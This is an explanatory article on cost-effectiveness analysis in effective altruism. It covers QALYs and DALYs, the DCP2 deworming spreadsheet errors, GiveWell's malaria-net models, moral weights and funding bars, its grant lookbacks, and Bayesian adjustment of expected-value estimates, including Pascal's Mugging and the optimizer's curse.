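# Cost-effectiveness analysis in effective altruism: GiveWell's spreadsheets and their limits

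## What cost-effectiveness analysis measures and where it came from

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares projects by how much of a chosen outcome, such as deaths averted or years of healthy life, each one produces per dollar. Health economists developed the method for governments and health services. It was later adopted by effective altruists, donors and researchers who use evidence and argument to try to work out where a given sum of money or time does the most good. The best-known user among them is GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that publishes the spreadsheets behind its grants.

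The method starts from a fixed budget and more programmes than the budget can cover. If every programme produces the same kind of outcome, the procedure is short: rank them by cost per unit and pay for them from the cheapest down until the money runs out. Usually, though, a new programme replaces or adds to something that already exists, so the analyst works with differences. The result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

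(cost of the new option − cost of the existing one) ÷ (outcome of the new option − outcome of the existing one)

Suppose the standard treatment for a disease costs £4,000 per patient and gives five years of healthy life, while a new drug costs £16,000 and gives five and a half. The drug costs £12,000 more and adds half a healthy year, a ratio of £24,000 per extra healthy year. Dividing the drug's whole cost by its whole benefit gives about £2,900 a year. That figure makes the drug look better, but it is useless because the standard treatment would have given the patient five of those years anyway.

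A health system needs a threshold to turn a cost-effectiveness ratio into a decision. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines England's National Health Service should fund. It long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a health weight. NICE explains that the health service must pay for each new medicine out of its existing budget, so a costlier medicine displaces some other service. NICE raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026 after a government decision.

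Economists dispute the level of the threshold. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, cite estimates that the health service produces a QALY at the margin for about £13,000. At that rate, the extra £12,000 for the drug above buys half a QALY but would have bought about 0.9 QALYs elsewhere. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the government raised the threshold under trade pressure from the United States, without evidence that displaced care had become less productive. A donor has no official threshold but faces the same trade-off, because money given to one charity can't go to another.

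### Quality-adjusted life years

A QALY combines length and quality of life in one number. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs, the same as eight years in full health.

Cost-effectiveness analysis is older than the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). *The QALY at 50* (Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2022) traces the modern method to American military research on weapon systems in the 1950s, the source of the phrase "bang for your buck". It was first applied to health in the early 1960s, when analysts divided the cost of nuclear shelters by the number of lives the shelters would presumably save, without considering the condition of the survivors. In a 1968 study of kidney disease, the economist Herbert Klarman adjusted for quality of life by counting life after a transplant as worth about a quarter more than life on dialysis,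 though he had no data to support that figure.

Two works of 1970 proposed ways to get such data. George Torrance wrote one as a doctoral thesis, commissioned by Ontario's health department; Sol Fanshel and James Bush wrote the other for planners in New York State. Between them they set out the methods that economists still use:

- In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health they would accept in place of a longer life with a condition. Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with the condition gives it a weight of 0.8.
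- In a standard gamble, they choose between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either cures or kills. If they are indifferent when the chance of a cure is 80%, the weight is again 0.8.
- In a person trade-off, they compare helping groups of different sizes in different states of health.

These interviews are slow, so most studies now use a questionnaire. NICE prefers the EQ-5D, in which patients report on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A formula fitted to the general public's judgements of different health states then converts the answers into a single weight.

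Multiplying years by weights makes sense only under fairly strong conditions. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets these out. A person who would give up two years out of ten to be rid of a condition must also be willing to give up eight out of forty. People must also be indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none, and studies consistently find that they are not. Han Bleichrodt, an economist who contributed to the review by Spencer and colleagues, still thinks the simple model works surprisingly well. He worries that the time trade-off and the standard gamble both produce weights that are too high, which biases policy toward extending lives over improving them.

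### Disability-adjusted life years

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) runs the other way and counts loss. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, and the total for a disease has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

To calculate the years lost to early death, the analyst multiplies the number of deaths at each age by the years that people of that age could still expect to live. To calculate the years lost to illness, the analyst multiplies time spent ill by a disability weight, where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. If a woman lives for ten years with an illness of weight 0.2 and then dies 30 years early, the illness accounts for 10 × 0.2 = 2 DALYs and the early death for 30, a total of 32. A programme that prevents all of this for $3,200 costs $100 per DALY averted.

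The World Bank was putting more money into health and wanted comparable estimates of health loss worldwide. At its request, Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and Dean Jamison produced the DALY for the Bank's 1993 World Development Report, *Investing in Health*. The DALY became the unit of the Global Burden of Disease study, which still continues. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) recounts that separate World Health Organization programmes had until then each estimated the toll of their own disease, and that these estimates tended to be too high. The DALY's creators wanted to separate measurement from advocacy, count non-fatal illness, and give economists a unit they could use directly in their calculations.

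That last aim mattered most for how donors later used it. The 1993 report was the first attempt to bring together cost-effectiveness results for many diseases in one measure, according to OHE's *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* The Global Burden of Disease study applies the same disability weights and life table to every country. With local life tables, a death in a country where people die young would count as a smaller loss. QALY weights, by contrast, usually come from the preferences of the local population. Disability weights now describe only loss of health, while QALY weights reflect how people value their quality of life. Some studies nevertheless calculate a disability weight by subtracting the QALY weight from one. Turner and colleagues advise such studies to acknowledge this as a limitation, and cite a Belgian study that found no linear relationship between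 the two sets of weights.

### Disputes over age, time and disability

In *Quantifying the burden of disease*, Murray (1994) presented the DALY's assumptions openly as social choices. One was to give a year of life a different weight at different ages, peaking at around 25, on the grounds that the young and the old depend on adults. Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-adjusted life years*, found the implications of this unacceptable. Thai researchers adopted most of the method in *Burden of disease in Thailand* but refused the age weights, because children and older people "should not be valued less than adults". The Global Burden of Disease study dropped age weights starting with its 2010 edition.

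It dropped discounting at the same time. The original DALY discounted future years by 3% annually, so a healthy year ten years away counted 26% less than one now. In the example above, discounting from the start of the illness cuts the 32 DALYs to about 16 and raises the cost per DALY from $100 to nearly $200, even though what happens to the woman is the same.

Anand and Hanson also rejected discounting, but its defenders have a better reply than they had on age. Nearly everyone discounts costs. If analysts discount costs but not health benefits, any programme looks better the longer a government delays it, because the discounted cost falls each year while the benefit stays the same. Turner and colleagues note that some economists think this paradox has little practical significance. In its 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization takes no side and asks analysts to report results with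 and without discounting health benefits. Many economic evaluations still discount DALYs even though the burden study doesn't, so published cost-per-DALY figures may not be comparable.

The most serious criticism of these units is that they undervalue the lives of disabled people. If life with some disability has a weight of 0.8, ten more years count as 8 QALYs for a person with that disability and 10 for a person in full health, so a funder who maximises QALYs will prefer to save the person in full health. For the 1996 revision of the DALY, a small group of health professionals set the weights partly by explicitly comparing the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending disabled people's lives.

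After much criticism, the study changed its question in the 2010 edition. Interviewers now describe two people to members of the public and ask which is healthier. The first of these surveys covered households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, along with an online sample. Because respondents judge people's health and not their worth, defenders can say that the weights only describe health, but the weights are still multiplied in the same way as before.

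Another reply is that the public overrates how bad many disabilities are. People who become paraplegic suffer badly at first and then partly adapt, so using their own valuations would often bring the weight closer to that of full health. Saving a disabled person's life would then count for more, but preventing the disability would count for less. Raising the QALY weight from 0.8 to 0.95, for instance, reduces the gain from prevention from 0.2 to 0.05 of a QALY per year. Critics of the newer DALY weights already complain that blindness counts for too little. No single weight can count a disabled person's life in full and also give much value to preventing the disability, so some health systems have stopped counting all gains equally. NICE, for example, has given extra weight to gains for the severely ill since 2022.

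### Borrowed league tables and the deworming error

A common unit let economists rank treatments for quite different diseases in one table. The most ambitious such ranking was the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), which the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two partners produced in 2006 with money from the Gates Foundation. In its overview chapter, *Intervention Cost-Effectiveness*, Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles (2006) cautioned that dollars per DALY could at best be one consideration among others. Many readers took the table more literally. GiveWell (2017) acknowledges that it relied largely on DCP2's estimates in its early years. Giving What We Can, a group founded in Oxford whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, also cited them.

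DCP2 put the cost of treating children for soil-transmitted worms at $3.41 per DALY, second only to hygiene promotion. By its estimates, a dollar spent on deworming bought as much health as about $34 spent on family planning. GiveWell thought the deworming estimate did not fit what it knew of the treatment, and corresponded with six scholars for months until it obtained the original spreadsheet. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, a GiveWell blog post from September 2011, lists five mistakes.

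Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom of one infection, cognitive impairment due to roundworm, and three of the mistakes inflated it:

- The analysts had taken children at risk of the impairment for children who had it. Only about 5% of those at risk do, so this overstated the number of cases 20 times.
- They had applied a count of cases per million children to a group of only 208,530 children, which overstated it about five times more.
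- They had used a disability weight of 0.463, almost half as bad as death, where the correct weight was 0.024. This slip was not theirs: the published Global Burden of Disease table had swapped the weights of two roundworm symptoms.

The other two mistakes concerned whipworm. Someone had also swapped two disability weights there, and had entered a twelve-month symptom as lasting 0.05 of a year. The duration error made deworming look worse than it was.

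A rough check would have exposed the problem. If 22% of the 110 million Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had an impairment of weight 0.463, they would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official figure for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, from November 2011, shows how far the answer moved as the corrections went in:

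| Version of the estimate | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Roundworm weight corrected | $23.92 |
| Case numbers and whipworm weights corrected, roundworm weight left as it was | $256 |
| All of these corrected | $529 |
| Whipworm duration corrected as well | $326 |
| Lifelong effects added | $138 |
| Separate estimate by a GiveWell volunteer, Jonah Sinick | $82.54 |

The published figure was therefore off by a factor of about 100. GiveWell thought the corrected figure of $326 was too high, mainly because it left out lasting effects, and its own best guess was $30 to $80. A year earlier, GiveWell had learned that DCP2 gave the figure for schistosomiasis, another worm disease, as $3.36 to $6.92 instead of $336 to $692 because of a misplaced decimal point.

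GiveWell suspected that the error went unnoticed for five years because of the unit. A doctor who knows worms well has no sense of whether $3.41 per DALY is plausible, and the people who could have spotted the error seldom have time to check a spreadsheet in detail. GiveWell first concluded that it should rely less on such calculations and look for strong evidence instead.

Some commenters defended cost-effectiveness estimates. William MacAskill (then William Crouch), a co-founder of Giving What We Can, admitted in a comment on GiveWell's September post that he had treated DCP2 as authoritative. But he argued that one bad source was no reason to distrust cost-effectiveness estimates in general, and that errors this easy to fix were a reason to spend more on checking them. The philosopher Nick Beckstead commented on the November post that GiveWell could make and publish its own estimates,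 and that relying on gut feeling after looking at the data would be even less transparent. GiveWell agreed that its argument did not count against making and publishing its own estimates.

GiveWell's later practice is closer to its critics' view than to its first reaction. It now does its own analysis for every grant it considers, publishes the details of those it recommends, and calls cost-effectiveness "the single most important input" in judging a programme's impact. Publication let outsiders check the work. In a 2013 guest post on GiveWell's blog, a reader who had gone through the spreadsheets reported a couple of further errors, including one in DCP2's spreadsheets. The same reader had been slow to realise that GiveWell recommended deworming mainly because treated children might earn more as adults. DALYs don't count that benefit, so GiveWell's models also needed moral weights, which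 set the value of a rise in income relative to averting a death.

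## How GiveWell builds an estimate and checks it against results

Most of GiveWell's models use three main inputs: how much harm a problem does, what it costs to reach people, and how much of the harm the programme prevents (*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, December 2023). GiveWell multiplies these, adds smaller benefits and makes deductions for what might go wrong. It states the result as a multiple of a benchmark, the good done per dollar by raising the consumption of people in extreme poverty with cash. According to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 year to programmes it expects to save about 86,000 lives.

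### A malaria-net campaign, row by row

The 2023 document includes a simplified model, small enough to follow by hand, of a campaign in Uganda by the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys insecticide-treated bed nets.

The calculation starts from an arbitrary grant of $1 million. GiveWell estimates that reaching one child under five costs $22, so the grant reaches about 45,455 children. The cost per child is far more than the price of a net because campaigns supply whole households, not only young children. The nets give 2.0 years of effective protection, or about 90,900 child-years. Malaria kills 0.6% of children under five each year, so 545 would die without the nets. GiveWell estimates that nets prevent 51% of these deaths. The grant therefore prevents about 278 child deaths, at roughly $3,600 each, before any adjustments.

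GiveWell's table lists 65,838 children reached, which implies a cost of about $15 per child. A cost of $22 fits the rest of the model better. Using $22 in the remaining rows gives a result close to GiveWell's published figure of 18 times the benchmark, while using 65,838 children gives about 26 times the benchmark.

None of these inputs is easy to observe. GiveWell put the most work into them in 2026 for its largest grant so far, which pays for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes that work.

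GiveWell used a national household survey to estimate the years of protection. Just after a campaign, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net. About 50% did after two years, and about 20% after three. Partly for this reason, GiveWell is paying for campaigns every 24 months in up to five provinces, instead of the government's usual 30.

The death rate is less certain. GiveWell uses 0.88% a year for the areas this grant covers, a figure from a model based on little direct data about malaria deaths. GiveWell looked for other evidence, including a study in Sierra Leone that took tissue samples after death and found malaria among the causes in about 43% of cases. GiveWell's corresponding estimate for the DRC is 56%, which it considers broadly similar. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a follow-up to an internal search for faults in GiveWell's models,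 reports that similar comparisons of several sources on disease burden led GiveWell to make about $34 million in grants it would otherwise have passed over, and to decline about $14 million.

The evidence for the effect of nets is stronger because it comes from a systematic review of trials in several countries. GiveWell uses the review to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a Congolese child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on where the child lives. Local variation like this can make nets much more cost-effective in one country than in another. In one 2023 version of its model, GiveWell estimated the cost-effectiveness of nets at 17.3 times the benchmark in Guinea and 4.8 times in Chad.

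### Moral weights and the final multiple

Nets also prevent some deaths among older people, and children who escape malaria may earn more as adults. GiveWell uses moral weights to convert all these benefits into one unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting the death of a child under five counts as about 116 units, and the weight peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine. GiveWell values income on a logarithmic scale, so a second doubling is worth the same as the first, although it takes twice as much money. A 10% rise is worth about 0.14 units a year.

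With these weights the rest of the Uganda model works out roughly as follows.

| Row | GiveWell's figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths averted | 278, at 116 units each | 32,300 units |
| Deaths averted at age five and over | +15% of the value above | 37,100 |
| Higher income in later life | +71% of the value of child deaths averted | 60,000 |
| Other benefits and downsides | +38% | 82,800 |
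| Risks specific to the charity | −4% | 79,500 |
| Funging | −33% | 53,300 |

That is 0.053 units per dollar. The benchmark is about 0.003, so the campaign does about 18 times as much good per dollar. GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentiles for this multiple are 7 and 27, so it sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure is below 7. Income is one of the least certain rows, with a range of 37% to 102%.

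The weights are value judgements, and changing them can reorder programmes. In GiveWell's spreadsheets of November 2025, deworming in Kenya scored about 35 times the benchmark and nets in Guinea about 23 times. Deworming gets its value from later earnings, while about 62% of the value of nets in the Uganda model comes from deaths averted. If a donor gave averting a death twice the weight, and the Uganda share held in Guinea, nets there would rise to about 37 and overtake deworming, which would stay at 35. The choice between nets and vitamin A supplements would hardly change, since both mainly prevent the deaths of young children.

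GiveWell's last big revision of its weights changed its estimates less than that. The 2020 weights, which drew partly on a study by the research organisation IDinsight, valued young children slightly more relative to everyone else. GiveWell found that this made its malaria and vitamin A charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to cash transfers and barely changed the estimate for deworming.

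### Funging and shared credit

The last deduction is for funging, which happens when a grant displaces money that another funder would have given. In Uganda it removes a third of the value. GiveWell expects the DRC grant to lead to the distribution of 92 million nets, but because of funging it counts only 46 million of them as additional. *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) therefore puts the cost at about $6 per additional net. GiveWell thinks that without its money roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have no mass campaign in 2027-2029, because the Global Fund, the largest malaria funder, limits how much any one country can receive.

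The funging adjustment accounts for donors who would have paid for the same thing, but it does little to account for donors who need each other. Suppose one funder buys nets, another pays to deliver them, and together they avert 1,000 deaths that neither could have averted alone. Each can truthfully claim all 1,000, so their claims add up to 2,000. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint credit, averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined, and here it gives each funder 500. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators go wrong when benefits arrive in lumps, because they predict what the next dollar will do from what past dollars did. In a campaign against female genital mutilation, for instance, persuading one more family may achieve nothing until enough families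 have refused, and then the custom collapses. Shapley values would solve this in principle, but computing them requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve, and nobody knows the tipping point in advance. Côté and Steuwer accept that net distribution isn't lumpy in this way, so their objection applies more to the kinds of charity GiveWell's method tends to miss than to its net model. For a funder deciding what to do next, it also seems better to ask what would happen without its money, as GiveWell does in its funging adjustment, than to divide credit. If someone else has already committed the delivery money, buying the nets averts all 1,000 deaths. Dividing credit matters when both funders are still deciding, or when someone adds up their claims afterwards.

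### The benchmark and the funding bar

The benchmark concerns a person who lives on $2.15 a day, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell chose it. At 0.003 units per dollar, doubling that person's consumption for a year costs about $330. This is less than the $785 that $2.15 a day adds up to over a year because the poverty line is stated at purchasing power parity, and an actual dollar buys much more in a poor country than in the United States.

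Until November 2025 GiveWell called its benchmark "cash" and based it on the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households without conditions. New research led GiveWell to conclude that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. Raising the benchmark to match would have cut every other programme's score to a third or a quarter of its previous value, even though those programmes achieved as much as before. GiveWell instead adopted a benchmark that counts only the increase in recipients' consumption and leaves out effects on health, deaths and the wider economy. It chose this definition partly because it gives nearly the same value as the old one, which keeps old and new scores comparable (GiveWell, 2026). GiveDirectly's programme now scores 3 to 4 times the benchmark.

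GiveWell uses a funding bar to help decide which grants to make. The bar is the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness at which it will normally fund a programme. GiveWell values averting a child's death at 116 units, so a programme whose only benefit is averting such deaths matches the benchmark at about $38,700 per death. A bar of 8 times the benchmark corresponds to about $4,800 per death, and a bar of 6 times to about $6,400. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and also considers other factors, such as an organisation's track record, especially when two estimates are close.

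The bar depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have. In January 2022, GiveWell was considering grants at 5 to 8 times the benchmark. By September 2025 the bar was about 10 times the benchmark, because GiveWell had raised less than expected relative to the opportunities it found. In 2026 it cut the bar from 8 to 6. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this cut may add around $90 million in grants that year, though most of what GiveWell funds scores well above 8.

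In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving made it mainly because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years, which will use up the cheapest ways of saving lives, so it thinks money does more good now than later. Rapid progress in AI is a secondary reason. Much of the expected money depends on the value of volatile assets, and Coefficient Giving warns that it may never arrive.

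Coefficient Giving also halved its own bar for global health, to a level it equates with about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. It wants the two bars to match, because while they differ, moving a dollar from the funder with the lower bar to the one with the higher bar does more good. GiveWell's bar was still 6 in September. Coefficient Giving says that GiveWell may lower its bar further, and that if it doesn't, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or giving GiveWell more money. An unchanged programme that scores 7 would have missed the bar in 2025 but clears it now.

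### What the lookbacks found

In a lookback, GiveWell compares what it forecast for a past grant with what it now believes happened. It published its first two lookbacks in July 2025 and discussed four with donors at a June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*.

The best result came from New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring infants for vaccination. GiveWell forecast that its first $17 million would avert about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. The cost fell as the programme grew and became more efficient, and also because the Nigerian currency lost value, though GiveWell hadn't worked out how much each contributed. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) originally said that all $120 million given to New Incentives would avert about 27,000 deaths. GiveWell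 corrected the figure to about 45,000 within two weeks.

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme in which the charity Evidence Action installs chlorine tanks beside rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. Evidence Action installed the dispensers on schedule and within budget. But only about a sixth of the people used the chlorine, compared with the roughly half that GiveWell had expected.

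A separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action's monitoring had shown, and a census of 69 villages then suggested that about 40% fewer Kenyans used the dispensers than Evidence Action had believed. In September 2025, GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant assumed a smaller error in Uganda and Malawi, and cut its cost-effectiveness estimate from 7 times the benchmark to 5. Independent surveyors then went to those two countries and found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, which meant the lookback had also been much too optimistic.

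The gap had more than one cause. Evidence Action's staff had departed from the written procedure for choosing households, and they judged chlorine levels by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, a method that can be biased by what the reader hopes to see. GiveWell did not renew the grant. Evidence Action announced in *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* that it would leave Malawi and shrink the Uganda programme to 55% of its reach.

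GiveWell reported results roughly in line with its expectations for the other two grants, but the evidence for them differs greatly in quality. The net lookback, on a 2023 grant in the DRC, is the only one of the four that tried to measure deaths. Campaigns reached the provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after it. At the webinar, Alex Cohen, who leads the team responsible, said GiveWell had expected child mortality to fall by about 25% and had found a drop very close to that.

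GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, which accompany the later $276 million grant, are more cautious. They report that mortality was 16%, or 1.3 percentage points, lower among children born in the year after a campaign, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher. That comparison alone does not rule out the possibility that the nets had no effect, but a joint test of all the groups born after a campaign gave stronger evidence that they did (p = 0.021). GiveWell's model predicts a fall of at most about 14% in deaths from all causes in such areas, which is close to 16% but well below a quarter. GiveWell also sent interviewers to five provinces, favouring places where campaigns had run into trouble. The interviewers heard of fraud, favouritism and nets turned into log rafts, but GiveWell thinks its model already allows for about this level of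 loss.

The pneumonia grants, about $13 million between 2016 and 2022, paid Results for Development to help Tanzania's government keep clinics supplied with amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. Because the government also wanted to improve supply, some of this rise might have happened without the grants. To estimate how much, GiveWell tracked medicines that the grants did not target. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) shows that the estimated effect depends heavily on which medicine is used for comparison. Between May 2020 and March 2022, availability of amoxicillin rose from 80% to 90%, while that of packs of zinc and rehydration salts fell from 69% to 59% and that of paracetamol rose from 62% to 99%. GiveWell admits that it should have chosen its comparison in advance. It now estimates the grants' cost-effectiveness at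 9 times the benchmark, with a middle range of 2 to 13, compared with 5 times when it made them.

Except in the net lookback, GiveWell estimated deaths averted by putting new inputs into a model like the original one. For New Incentives, it had new data on costs and enrolment but no new trial. It did not revisit how many Tanzanian children die of pneumonia or how well amoxicillin prevents those deaths, and it still doesn't know within a factor of three how much chlorinated water reduces child deaths. If one of those older inputs is wrong, both the forecast and the lookback are wrong.

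The four grants also can't show an average success rate, because GiveWell picked them. It chose the grants for its first lookbacks because they were large or otherwise important, enough time had passed, and the findings could inform upcoming decisions. The webinar left out one of those first two lookbacks, which covered a grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria. New data showed that vitamin A deficiency was less common than GiveWell had thought, and that more children would have received the supplements anyway. GiveWell had forecast that the grant would avert 2,200 deaths and now estimates about 450.

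## Correcting estimates for error and for selection

In August 2011, a month before GiveWell reported the mistakes behind DCP2's deworming figure, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors shouldn't take such estimates literally even when nobody has made a mistake. His blog post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), opposed what he called the "explicit expected-value" approach. Donors who follow this approach use rough guesses to calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They reason that the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and give to the option with the highest estimate.

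One of Karnofsky's examples was William MacAskill's 2010 assessment of Deworm the World, a charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes in Kenya and India. MacAskill reasoned that even if the charity wasted the rest, it would avert a DALY for $4.60 ($3.40 ÷ 0.74), so donors could recommend it without knowing what the rest achieved. This seemingly cautious allowance for waste raised the estimated cost by only about a third, while the $3.40 was itself too low by a factor of about 100.

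### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Karnofsky compared a new restaurant, whose three reviews average 5 stars, with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would rather eat at the older one, but ranking by average alone puts the new one first. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. By this method the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the older one scores 4.70.

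The site's average works as a prior, which is what one believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. A Bayesian adjustment moves the estimate toward the prior, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. Charities have no count of reviews to measure reliability, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general version. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then:

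adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an estimate with twice the error gets a quarter of the weight. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a programme is worth 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate count equally and the adjusted figure is 5. An error of 0.5 gives 8, and an error of 2 gives 2. With an error of 10, the estimate has almost no effect and the adjusted figure is about 0.1.

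The prior is hard to determine because it could describe the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charitable gift, and nobody has measured any of these. A reader named David Barry showed in a comment how much the choice matters. He assumed that a charity saving a life for $100 was more cost-effective than 95% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260.

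For this reason, neither Karnofsky nor Amodei wanted donors to apply the formula to real charities. They used it to explain why raw estimates mislead, and Karnofsky drew rules of thumb from it. One was to trust conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of evidence, since the errors in the evidence partly cancel out.

Many readers took the post as an attack on maximising expected value. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, replied that the problem was using unadjusted numbers, not choosing the option with the highest expected value. Karnofsky agreed, and said that he too gives to do the most expected good. He objected to calculations that leave out most of what the donor knows.

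### Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky also applied the formula to a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens, if refused, to use magic to harm an unimaginably large number of people. A literal calculation seems to require paying, because however small the chance that the threat is real, the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh it.

Keep the prior at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call the claimed value of paying X, and suppose the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The top line of the formula is then 0 + X/X², or 1/X, and the bottom line is 1 + 1/X². Dividing gives:

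adjusted value = X ÷ (X² + 1)

After adjustment, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. So bigger threats deserve less attention, as Karnofsky thought common sense required.

The adjusted value falls toward zero only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. If the error stays at 10 however large X becomes, the adjusted value is X ÷ 101, so the stranger can still win by naming a bigger number.

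The shape of the distributions also matters. Karnofsky wrote that the analysis extends to log-normal distributions, in which quantities vary by multiples, if one applies it to the logarithms. It does, but the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the prior centres on 1, and both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The adjustment then halves the logarithm of the claim, so a claim of 100 has an adjusted median of 10 and a claim of a million has one of 1,000. Widening the error to a factor of 1,000 reduces these medians to about 1.6 and 4, but the larger claim's is still higher. Karnofsky's result holds only if the error on the logarithmic scale also grows with the claim, as it might when someone claims to save 10⁵⁰ lives without any evidence.

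Ord doubted that either kind of distribution fits the case. The stranger either has magic powers or doesn't, so the value of paying is almost certainly either X or nothing. When the threat grows a thousandfold, the expected value of paying falls only if the chance that the threat is true falls by more than a thousandfold. Karnofsky replied that he was modelling the error in a guess about an action's expected value, not the outcomes, and that normal and log-normal distributions are reasonable approximations for such guesses.

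A related objection is that a normal prior's tails may be too thin. Under a normal prior, the chance that an action's true value is more than ten standard deviations above average is about 1 in 10²³, so almost no evidence could establish it. If a few actions are vastly better than the rest, the right prior has a fatter tail and pulls extreme estimates down less. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, reworked the argument with very fat-tailed distributions, but reported medians because the means came out unrealistically high. He thought the same points held for means. That is hard to accept without a worked case, because a median doesn't reflect the rare, enormous outcomes that make the mugging a problem for someone who maximises expected value. The formula gives good grounds for discounting poorly supported claims, but it doesn't prove that larger claims are always worth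 less.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder whose estimates are right on average will tend to be disappointed by the programmes it picks, because picking the highest estimate favours programmes whose value was overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 more than the option is worth.

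The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. If the three true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

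In this example the analyst has still chosen as well as the evidence allows. The statistician Andrew Gelman says in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic naive estimate of the result, not a bad decision. When all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, adjusting them lowers the figures but doesn't change their ranking.

Adjusting estimates towards a prior can change the ranking of programmes when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose programmes of a certain kind have a prior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. A speculative programme has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 15, so the estimate gets 10% of the weight and the prior mean gets 90%, which gives an adjusted figure of 6.5. A well-studied programme has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 2.5. Its estimate gets 80% of the weight, so its adjusted figure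 is 9, which is higher than the speculative programme's even though its original estimate was half as large.

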